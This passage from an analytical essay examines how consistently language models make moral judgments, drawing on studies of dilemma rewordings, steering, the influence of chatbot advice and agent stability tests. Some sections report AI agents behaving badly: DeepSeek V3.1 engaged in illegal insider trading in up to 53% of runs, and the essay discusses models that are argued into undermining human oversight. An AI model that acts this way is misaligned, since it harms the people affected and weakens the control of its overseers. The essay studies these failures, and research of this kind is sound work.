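The models' ratings of the original acts correlated with people's at between 0.97 and 0.99. Of these acts, 16 were clearly good and 14 were clearly bad. Judging from the published averages, a respondent who gave all the good acts one rating and all the bad acts another would also reach a correlation of 0.99. The high correlations therefore show little more than that the models can tell good acts from bad ones, and they are not strong evidence of recall.

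The models may also have treated some of the changes as typing errors and read "shave" as "shame". The instructions said that surprising words were not mistakes, but the models may not have followed them. When Tjuatja and colleagues misspelled words in opinion polls, they counted a change in a model's answers as a fault. Training a model to ignore small differences in spelling could therefore improve its result on that test and worsen its result on this one.

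Centaur was trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, but its ratings changed hardly more than those of Llama 3.1. Cheung and colleagues found that it lacked the chatbot version's strong biases, so training a model to answer like people in one respect evidently doesn't make it answer like them in another.

### Adding a reason to break a rule

All four of those models are from 2024 or earlier, or built on one that is. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used a different test of whether models respond to relevant changes, and ran it on 22 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule and the other keeps it. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

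Sauter and Schirmer changed the dilemmas in three ways. They stated the good consequences of breaking the rule (killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes), described suffering vividly (a recording carries the hostages' terrified screams) or put someone close in danger (the hostages are "your family"). They measured the effect as a preference shift:

shift = P(breaking the rule in the changed version) − P(breaking the rule in the basic version)

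If a model chooses to kill the leader in 30% of its answers to the basic version and 42% when the hostages are family, the shift is 0.12. Each probability came from 60 answers, spread over three question formats and both orders of the options. Using both orders cancels out any bias toward the option listed first or second.

Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, and each person saw only one version of each scenario. The model figures below are averages for all 22 models on the 108 scenarios that had all three changes, calculated from the published averages for open and closed models.

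| Change to the dilemma | Shift in people | Average shift in models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone close is in danger | 0.122 | 0.05 |
| Vivid suffering | 0.105 | 0.06 |
| Stated consequences | 0.083 | 0.10 |

People seem to have changed their judgments most for close relations and least for stated consequences, while the models did the opposite. But the true order among people could easily be different, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.19 for relations and from 0.04 to 0.13 for consequences.

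The order of these effects in models is better supported. The human survey covered only four moral rules, about killing, taking away freedom, breaking the law and doing one's duty, so the choice of scenarios might have produced the contrast. But under all four rules, the models' judgments shifted least in response to close relations, and they shifted most in response to consequences under every rule except duty.

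The instructions may explain part of the difference. Sauter and Schirmer told people to go with their gut feeling, and suggest that family and suffering appeal to intuition while consequences take more thought. The models answered with reasoning switched off. Switching it on in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B changed most shifts by no more than 1.5 points, though Qwen's shift for consequences fell by 5.9.

The study tested no irrelevant changes, a larger gap that Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge. Stating the consequences made a scenario about 10 words longer on average, and describing suffering made it about 12 words longer, but making the victim a relative added only one or two. Models' judgments might shift partly because an extra clause draws attention to one of the options. Adding a neutral clause of the same length would show how much of the shift this explains.

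Without that check, we can't place any of the 22 models in the table of four outcomes. GPT-5.1 moved by only 4 to 5 points for each change, which could mean that its judgments are firm or that it is rigid. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally moved less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models moved more.

### Agreeing about the case and agreeing about the change

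A model might agree with people about a basic scenario and still respond differently when the facts change. Sauter and Schirmer sorted the answers to each of 20 basic scenarios into "break the rule", "keep the rule" and "ambiguous". GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 13, more than any other model. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed on only 7, but its answers shifted more like people's when the facts changed. The correlation between its shifts and people's was 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for suffering, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

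Sauter and Schirmer conclude from cases like this that the two kinds of agreement are "largely detached". Their full results don't quite support this. If we average each model's three shift correlations, that average correlates at about 0.6 with agreement on the basic scenarios across the 22 models. Models with higher agreement on the basic scenarios therefore tend to have higher agreement on the shifts, though not always. The phrase in the paper's appendix, "partially decoupled", fits the figures better.

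The survey was also too small to measure agreement on shifts well. About 33 people judged each version of a scenario, so each human shift has a standard error of 10 to 12 points. The shifts for consequences had a standard deviation of about 11 points across scenarios, and chance could account for nearly all of that variation, so even a model that responded exactly as the wider population does might show almost no correlation with the shifts of these 132 people. For suffering and relations, chance could account for roughly half the variation.

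### Turning the response up or down

Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could adjust how strongly a model responds to such changes. They computed a direction by averaging the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's internal states when it read the basic and changed versions of the same scenarios, giving more weight to scenarios where the change had moved the model's answer. Adding this direction to the internal state while the model read a new dilemma increased the shift in its answer, and subtracting it reduced the shift to about zero or below.

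They then tested the adjusted model on moral questions with agreed answers. At the strongest setting for reducing its response to suffering, its accuracy on commonsense moral questions fell from 71% to 59%. A developer who used this setting to make the model less easily swayed by emotional language would also have made it worse at ordinary moral judgments, and a test of stability alone would not have revealed this.

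The same model scored 49.7% on the questions about duty and 50.1% on those about justice at every setting. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would also score about 50%, but the scores would vary between settings. We would expect unchanging scores from a model that gives the same answer to every question.

### When people disagree about what matters

Suppose a model is 12 points more likely to kill the gang leader when the hostages are "your family". Someone who thinks we owe more to relatives than to strangers could call this sound moral sensitivity, while someone who thinks every hostage's life should count equally could call it bias. People also moved by about 12 points, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because whether an AI should copy human sensitivities is a separate question.

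Vivid descriptions of suffering are just as difficult to judge. Anyone would assume that hostages are terrified, so describing their screams arguably adds no new fact, and a shift in judgment would be a framing effect. But in a dilemma about assisted death, a description of the patient's agony may give the reader new information about how bad her condition is. Such descriptions changed people's judgments in the survey but hardly affected those of most models. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety training limited the models' response, which some would consider a fault and others a reasonable precaution.

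Even stating the consequences is partly a change of emphasis. Saving the hostages already implies preventing innocent deaths, though preventing the gang's further crimes is new information. Sauter and Schirmer call all three changes morally relevant but also say they leave the underlying physical consequences the same. If only the emphasis changed, one could argue that the models' judgments should not have shifted at all, and that the largest shifts, which look like sensitivity to moral differences, show where the models were most easily swayed.

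A model can shift its answer in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, some models went from never banning the user to always banning him when the text mentioned sleepless nights and anxiety. Most people would probably agree that this distress is relevant, but it is hard to see why it should completely reverse the answer.

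Before testing, a tester should therefore sort the changes into those that should not affect the judgment, those that should move it in a stated direction, and those that are open to dispute. It helps if the people doing the sorting have different moral outlooks and haven't seen any model's responses. Kilov and colleagues had two experts check the irrelevant details they had added, and the experts agreed almost completely on the first 30 cases. Two experts may be enough for incidental details, but two people who agree about family obligations might do so because they share a moral view.

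When a change should affect the answer, the tester should also say roughly how large a shift would be reasonable. When people dispute whether a change should matter, the tester can report the shift without calling it a pass or a failure, or score it separately under each moral view. Retelling a quarrel from another viewpoint, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did, is a disputed change unless the retelling preserves everything a reader could reasonably use to assign blame.

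A model's intended use can settle some disputes about which differences should matter. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal AI system might need to follow rules strictly, while a personal assistant might need to give weight to relationships. A tester could then count the same 12-point shift for family as a failure in the legal system and a pass in the assistant, provided the criterion was recorded before either model answered.

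## Deciding how consistent an AI system should be

The kind of consistency an AI system needs depends on whether it imitates voters for a pollster, gives moral advice or can close a valve in a chemical plant. Researchers have used or defended at least five standards of consistency, and each suits some of these uses better than others.

### Measuring models against people

The most lenient standard is that a model must be no less consistent than ordinary people. Jung and colleagues applied a version of it when they accepted any model whose answers to reworded questionnaires fell within the human range. One argument for this standard is that we already let ordinary people sit on juries, advise their friends and decide for relatives who can't speak for themselves. If they are consistent enough for that, it seems arbitrary to demand more of a machine.

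But people often ask for advice because they don't trust their own first reaction. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) notes that other researchers had proposed using bots to aid moral judgment because bots have no emotions to interfere with it. A bot whose judgments change as often as its users' can't help them in this way. Human inconsistency also doesn't provide a single limit for AI systems, since the people in Rehren's study reversed 6% of their judgments about one dilemma within a week and 20% about another.

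We could ask instead that a model be no worse than trained experts, which is how we usually judge people who give advice for a living. For consistency, this standard may be no stricter than the previous one, because the order of the questions influenced philosophers at least as much as it influenced other people. Experts may be a better comparison for the skill of noticing what matters in a case. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared six models with professional philosophers and with non-experts. Several models did significantly worse than people at this skill when the researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones.

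### Perfect stability, human instability and several outlooks

A much stricter standard is that no irrelevant change should affect the answer. Krügel and colleagues call consistency an uncontroversial ethical requirement, though they accept that human judgment tends to fall short of it. The standard is also practical, because a tester can apply it without knowing the right answers. Kilov and colleagues tested stability partly for this reason. The obvious alternative, having one model grade another's moral answers, works only if someone has already shown that the grader is good at the task.

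The main objection is that no known respondent meets this standard, so it can't help us decide which systems are good enough to use. It also counts all flips equally. Wavering between two almost equally good options does little harm, but a single flip on a clear case could be disastrous.

A system that stands in for survey respondents should be as inconsistent as people are, and in the same ways. Moore and colleagues make this point about simulated social media users. This match is hard to check, because researchers can only know whether a simulation reacts to a new wording as people would by trying the wording on people. Once they have done that, they may no longer need the simulation.

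Under the last standard, a model should be consistent within each of several acceptable moral outlooks. According to Wasson and colleagues, Haas and her co-authors argue that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments in parallel. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar would judge models by whether they are reasonable, consistent and steerable, rather than by whether they match a supposed moral truth. A tester might tell a model to reason as a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, and then as a Kantian, who judges them by duties that hold whatever the consequences. The model should answer consistently within each role, even if its answers differ between the two.

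Models may reason better under some ethical outlooks than others. *MoReBench* (Chiu, 2026) used 150 examples to test reasoning under five ethical frameworks and found that models favored some, including forms of utilitarianism and Kantian ethics.

This standard can also excuse almost any inconsistency. Suppose a model recommends turning the trolley when the question uses the word "save" and refuses when it uses "kill". One could say the model answered first as a consistent utilitarian and then as a consistent Kantian. But then the wording determined the outlook, which is no better than the wording determining the answer. The user or tester therefore has to choose the outlook before the model answers, and a consistency test still can't show which outlooks are acceptable.

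### Whether human fallibility excuses a model

People who defend models often say that humans are inconsistent too. This is a good reply to the claim that an inconsistent model can't have values, but a much weaker reply to concerns about the consequences of using one, because a single model may answer questions that would otherwise go to a thousand different people.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice about the same dilemma, each from a different human adviser. The advisers recommend acting 60% of the time under one wording and 45% under another, so changing the wording reduces the number of recommendations to act from 600 to 450. More than 150 people might get different advice, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If all 1,000 instead ask one model that always recommends acting under the first wording and never does under the second, changing the wording changes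 the advice all of them get.

The model doesn't necessarily make more mistakes. Suppose acting is right, and an app's designer chooses which of the two wordings to put to the adviser. Human advisers would mislead 400 people under the first wording and 550 under the second. The model would mislead nobody under the first and all 1,000 people under the second. If the two wordings are equally likely, the averages are 475 for the human advisers and 500 for the model. The difference is that the model's mistakes all occur under one wording.

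Shared mistakes are harder to notice. Under the second wording, two independent human advisers would disagree about half the time, and the person would see from their disagreement that the question is hard. If she asks the model again in the same words, it will give the same answer, which may wrongly reassure her.

This problem arises when everyone uses the same model and the model always gives the same answer to the same wording. A model that recommended acting in 60% of runs under one wording and 45% under the other would recommend acting about 150 fewer times in 1,000 cases under the second wording, the same change as with the human advisers. If the developer then set the temperature to 0, the model would always give its more likely answer, and the change would grow from 150 to 1,000. The model would then be perfectly consistent when users repeat a question but far more sensitive to how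 they word it.

One reply is that a developer can find a single model's bias and correct it once. Before release, the developer can test the model on both wordings thousands of times, which no one could do with 1,000 human advisers. The software could then ask the model every question in both wordings and give a recommendation only if the answers agree. That would protect all 1,000 users at once. Human advisers would each need training, and the results for philosophers suggest it might not work.

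This is a real advantage of models, but a developer can claim it only after looking for the bias. Users will phrase their questions in ways no tester thought of. Corrections can also cause new problems, as Sauter and Schirmer found when they made Llama 3.1 less responsive to suffering, and a bad correction reaches every user as quickly as a good one. So this advantage is a reason for developers to search for shared errors before release, but little reason for users to tolerate those errors in the meantime.

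### What inconsistent advice does to users

The consistency of a model's moral advice matters mainly because people don't ignore that advice, as Krügel and colleagues found. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several versions of the question of whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes favoured the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, and the researchers kept three of each kind.

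A week later, they recruited 1,851 Americans online. Each person read one of the six answers and then judged either the trolley dilemma or the footbridge dilemma. Some read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others read that the same advice came from a "moral advisor." The analysis covered the 767 people who could later identify both the source and the direction of the advice.

The advice influenced judgments in both dilemmas, whichever source the researchers named. In the footbridge dilemma, advice from the "moral advisor" reversed the majority judgment. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot did little to reduce its influence, though its effect may have been somewhat weaker in the footbridge dilemma (p = 0.054).

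Most participants didn't realise how much the advice had affected them. When asked what they would have thought without it, 80% said they would have made the same judgment. Yet these imagined judgments differed according to which advice people had read. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice.

The effect on ordinary users may be smaller than these results suggest. As planned, the researchers excluded anyone who misidentified the advice or its source. This removed 59% of the sample, and the people who remained had probably paid more attention to the advice. Nobody in the experiment judged a dilemma without advice, so we can't tell whether advice for the sacrifice had more influence than advice against it.

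Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "corrupts" its users' moral judgment, because its own stance was random. Their experiment shows that its advice influences users, which would be just as worrying if the advice were consistent and bad. A model that always favoured pushing the man would have moved everyone in the same direction. Inconsistent advice leaves the overall balance of opinion closer to where it was, but it makes individual judgments depend partly on luck.

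A follow-up, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), involved 1,925 people in two studies. ChatGPT's advice again influenced moral judgments, about as much as an expert's advice did. It also affected some nonmoral decisions, but had no effect when ChatGPT recommended taking a small reward immediately. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence. People who were especially afraid of making wrong decisions followed advice from both ChatGPT and the expert more, regardless of how much they trusted AI.

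Krügel and colleagues suggest that chatbots should decline to take sides on moral questions, or ideally present the arguments on both sides with a warning. They admit a chatbot may not recognise a subtle everyday dilemma as a moral question. They have more confidence in teaching users about the limits of chatbots, for example by encouraging them to ask for opposing arguments. This would also help with shared errors, because a user who asks for the other side no longer depends on the one answer her wording produced.

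### What a steady answer leaves open

A model that always put its owner's profits above its customers' safety could pass every test of consistency, because its answers would stay the same however the questions were worded and its choices would form a ranking with no contradictions.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) give a real example in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They tested models as agents, which act through software tools without a person approving each step. In one scenario, the agent signs up customers for a financial service, and a customer wants a direct answer about how the company uses personal data. The company allows the agent to answer directly but would prefer it to send a link to the privacy policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the direct answer almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference in 85% to 90% of runs. Their overall scores were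 0.81 and 0.80 out of 1. At most one of these policies can be right, but we can't tell which from the scores. Libert and colleagues intend this, because they want a minimum that any acceptable system should meet, whatever its values.

Haas and her co-authors also want tests to find out whether a model answers for relevant reasons. One obstacle is what they call the facsimile problem. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains it, a tester can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A model that has read thousands of discussions of the trolley problem could give steady, well-argued answers without being able to handle a new case.

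They therefore ask for questions that models can't have encountered before, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want testers to repeat each scenario in different wordings and formats, and to change both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

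Finally, they are concerned that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, which they suggest may require a global effort to write tests for particular cultures. A model could then give different answers in different places and still pass, provided that the differences follow local norms. A tester who only counted how often the model's answers changed between countries would wrongly fail it for following those norms.

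### Changing an answer for a reason

A good adviser sometimes changes her mind. The philosopher John Rawls described a method for doing this well, in which people compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and adjust both until they fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium.

Someone who believes that we should always save the greater number, and also that it is wrong to kill a patient for his organs, can't consistently hold both views. She might weaken the principle, or she might decide that her reaction to the transplant case was mistaken. Either way, she will contradict something she said earlier, so she will look less consistent when measured by flip rate, even though her views now fit together better.

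This defence doesn't apply to every change, however. We would expect someone who has really revised her view to keep the new view when asked again and to apply it to similar cases. Most of the reversals in Rehren's study didn't last, so reflection can't explain much of the inconsistency in people.

A language model has an extra difficulty here, because it may compare two cases carefully, revise its answer and state a new principle, but will usually begin the next conversation without any of this. A tester can still check whether the revision makes sense within one conversation by asking about a third case that the new principle should settle. A useful second test is to give the model an equally polished argument for the other side in a separate conversation. If the model accepts both arguments, it is probably just agreeing with whoever is speaking.

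A weakness of reflective equilibrium is that the result may depend on where the person starts. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed the order of the cases, they changed which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. Someone who begins with cruel judgments could end up with cruel principles that fit those judgments perfectly. Reflection gives us a reason to permit some changes of answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the new answer is better.

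### Whether a coherent ranking protects an agent

The money-pump argument gives a reason to demand more coherence. Suppose an agent manages a charity's budget and prefers project A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it currently funds A, it will pay a small fee to switch to C, another to switch from C to B, and a third to switch from B back to A. It has then paid three fees and is funding the project it started with. Wasson and colleagues mention this argument in support of their requirement that moral choices form a ranking.

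One objection is that the agent could notice what is happening and refuse the next trade. Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that a trade may lose its value for someone who has already made the earlier ones. In reply, other philosophers have designed more elaborate series of offers to exploit even an agent that looks ahead. The objection is weaker for a language model than for a person, because a model that begins each task with no memory of the last may have no record that it has already paid.

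Another objection is that some options may have no ranking. A person may be unable to say whether a betrayal is worse than an injury, and may be right not to force an answer. Requiring a complete ranking rules this out. People also seem to manage fairly well with somewhat inconsistent preferences, partly because few meet a trader who knows which offers would exploit the inconsistencies. An agent that handles thousands of transactions with strangers is more likely to meet one.

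An agent that chooses with some randomness can also be exploited even if its ranking is coherent. Suppose it always ranks A above B but makes the opposite choice 7.6% of the time, which would produce the 14% retest flip rate found in people. If a trader keeps offering B in exchange for A plus a tiny fee, the agent will accept about one in 13 offers. The trader can then charge the agent another fee to switch back, and repeat the process for as long as the agent keeps answering. Protecting the agent would require either a coherent ranking with a low retest flip rate or a limit on how often anyone can ask it to reconsider.

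### What developers say they want

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, generally favors good judgment over strict rules, because rules can lead to bad results in situations that their writers didn't foresee. Anthropic accepts that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It sees a stronger case for rules when mistakes would have severe consequences, when a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model.

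Anthropic also limits how far an argument should be able to change Claude's behaviour. It wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even if someone has convinced Claude that doing so would be right and Claude is confident in its reasoning. Reflective equilibrium would allow a change of mind here, but Anthropic wants Claude to stay firm because training is imperfect and could leave a model with bad values or mistaken beliefs. A model with bad values might reason very consistently to a harmful conclusion.

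OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the *Model Spec* as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The 27 October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* uses a chain of command to settle conflicts between the company's goals for its models. A chain of command implies a particular kind of consistency, in which rewording two conflicting instructions shouldn't change which one takes priority.

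Both companies say that their models may not yet behave as described. Any limit on how many answers may change when a question is reworded has to be based on what the system will be used for, because neither a preference for good judgment nor a chain of command provides one.

### Setting a limit for three uses

When a model simulates survey respondents, its answers should shift with the wording of a question about as much as theirs did. Suppose 60% of 500 people say yes to one wording and 45% of another 500 say yes to a second. The net shift is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so a simulation whose answers shift by 9 to 21 points is compatible with the survey. Its share of yes answers under each wording should also be within about 4 points of the human figure.

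Testers should include questions that divide people, because a model can look like a good substitute for people when it is tested only on questions where they agree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models matched people's judgments on dilemmas where most people agreed, but failed to capture the variety of opinion where people were divided. The models also relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the gap between models and people.

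If the simulation is meant to follow the same individuals over time, it should match the overall shares, and each simulated person should also change her answers about as often as a real person does. For dilemmas like Rehren's, that would be about 14% of the time after a week.

A moral adviser should be less affected by wording than the people it replaces. The excess flip rate measures this well across many questions, but the net shift on each question also matters because of the shared-error problem. One reasonable limit is that no rewording should change a larger share of the model's recommendations than it would change among human advisers. In the example of the 1,000 people, that limit would be 15 points. Where nobody has tested human advisers, the average framing effect of about 9 points found by McDonald and colleagues could serve as a provisional limit, though most of their evidence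 comes from a single type of problem.

The tester should use the actual product's settings and check that the adviser responds to relevant facts. When the adviser's answers to two wordings of a question conflict, it could present the considerations on both sides, and the tester would then check whether those considerations stay the same across wordings.

An agent acting alone needs the strictest limit, because nobody may catch its mistakes before they cause harm. Libert and colleagues propose four conditions for such agents:

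| Condition | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Stability | Make the same choice when only the wording changes |
| Monotonicity | Keep its choice or move in one direction as the stakes rise, without moving back |
| Decisiveness | Choose predictably, rather than acting in about half of runs |
| Pareto viability | Take the option that everyone affected prefers and the people in authority permit |

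They tested nine models in the data-policy scenario and two others. In one, a monitoring agent detects a chemical leak but has orders to wait for legal review. In the other, a support agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity, and ran each combination 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. They also wrote versions in which new information removed the conflict and made one choice clearly right.

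No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. Paraphrasing alone changed how often eight of the nine models took an action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Good results in one scenario also didn't carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy.

The stability score can make a large effect look small. It is calculated by dividing the variance between paraphrases, after subtracting sampling noise, by its largest possible value, then taking the square root and subtracting the result from 1. If five paraphrases led an agent to act in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of runs at every level of severity, it would score about 0.72, despite the 40-point gap between the lowest and highest rates. Doubling the same noise-corrected variance gives the average excess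 flip rate between pairs of paraphrases, which here is about 4.6%. For an agent, the tester should report the largest difference between paraphrases alongside any average, since a single bad wording may be enough to cause a bad decision.

The decisiveness score has a different problem, which is that Libert and colleagues calculate it after averaging over the paraphrases. If an agent always acts under two paraphrases and never acts under the other three, its average is 40% and it scores 0.04 out of 1, even though it makes the same choice every time it is given the same prompt. So a low score doesn't show that an agent is choosing at random. To fix the fault, a developer would need to calculate decisiveness for each paraphrase separately.

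In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score for decisiveness but made the right choice in only about 72% of the versions with a clear answer. It sometimes gave a direct answer even after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online. GPT-5.4 always made the right choice in these versions but was unstable when the right choice was unclear. An agent like GPT-5.4 might be safer if it could recognise unclear cases and wait for a person to decide.

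Libert and colleagues suggest that these agents may not be the kind of thing we can align with human values at all. This goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from three scenarios chosen because both options were defensible. They tested no human participants, who might also react differently to five versions of such a story. They warn more convincingly that training models to score well on these conditions might produce rigid rule-followers, so they recommend using the conditions to check models, not as a training goal.

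The temperature setting can also affect a model's choices. In a separate experiment, Libert and colleagues gave models a chance to engage in illegal insider trading and ran each model 300 times at each temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature.

Even 300 refusals in 300 runs may not be enough evidence for an agent with real power. If a model never fails in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 runs. At that rate, an agent that made 10,000 such decisions a year could still break the law 100 times. If its owner could accept no more than five serious failures a year, the rate would have to be below 0.05%. Confirming that would take about 6,000 runs without a failure, spread over the wordings the agent is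 likely to encounter. Where that much testing is impractical, the owner can require a person to approve the action.
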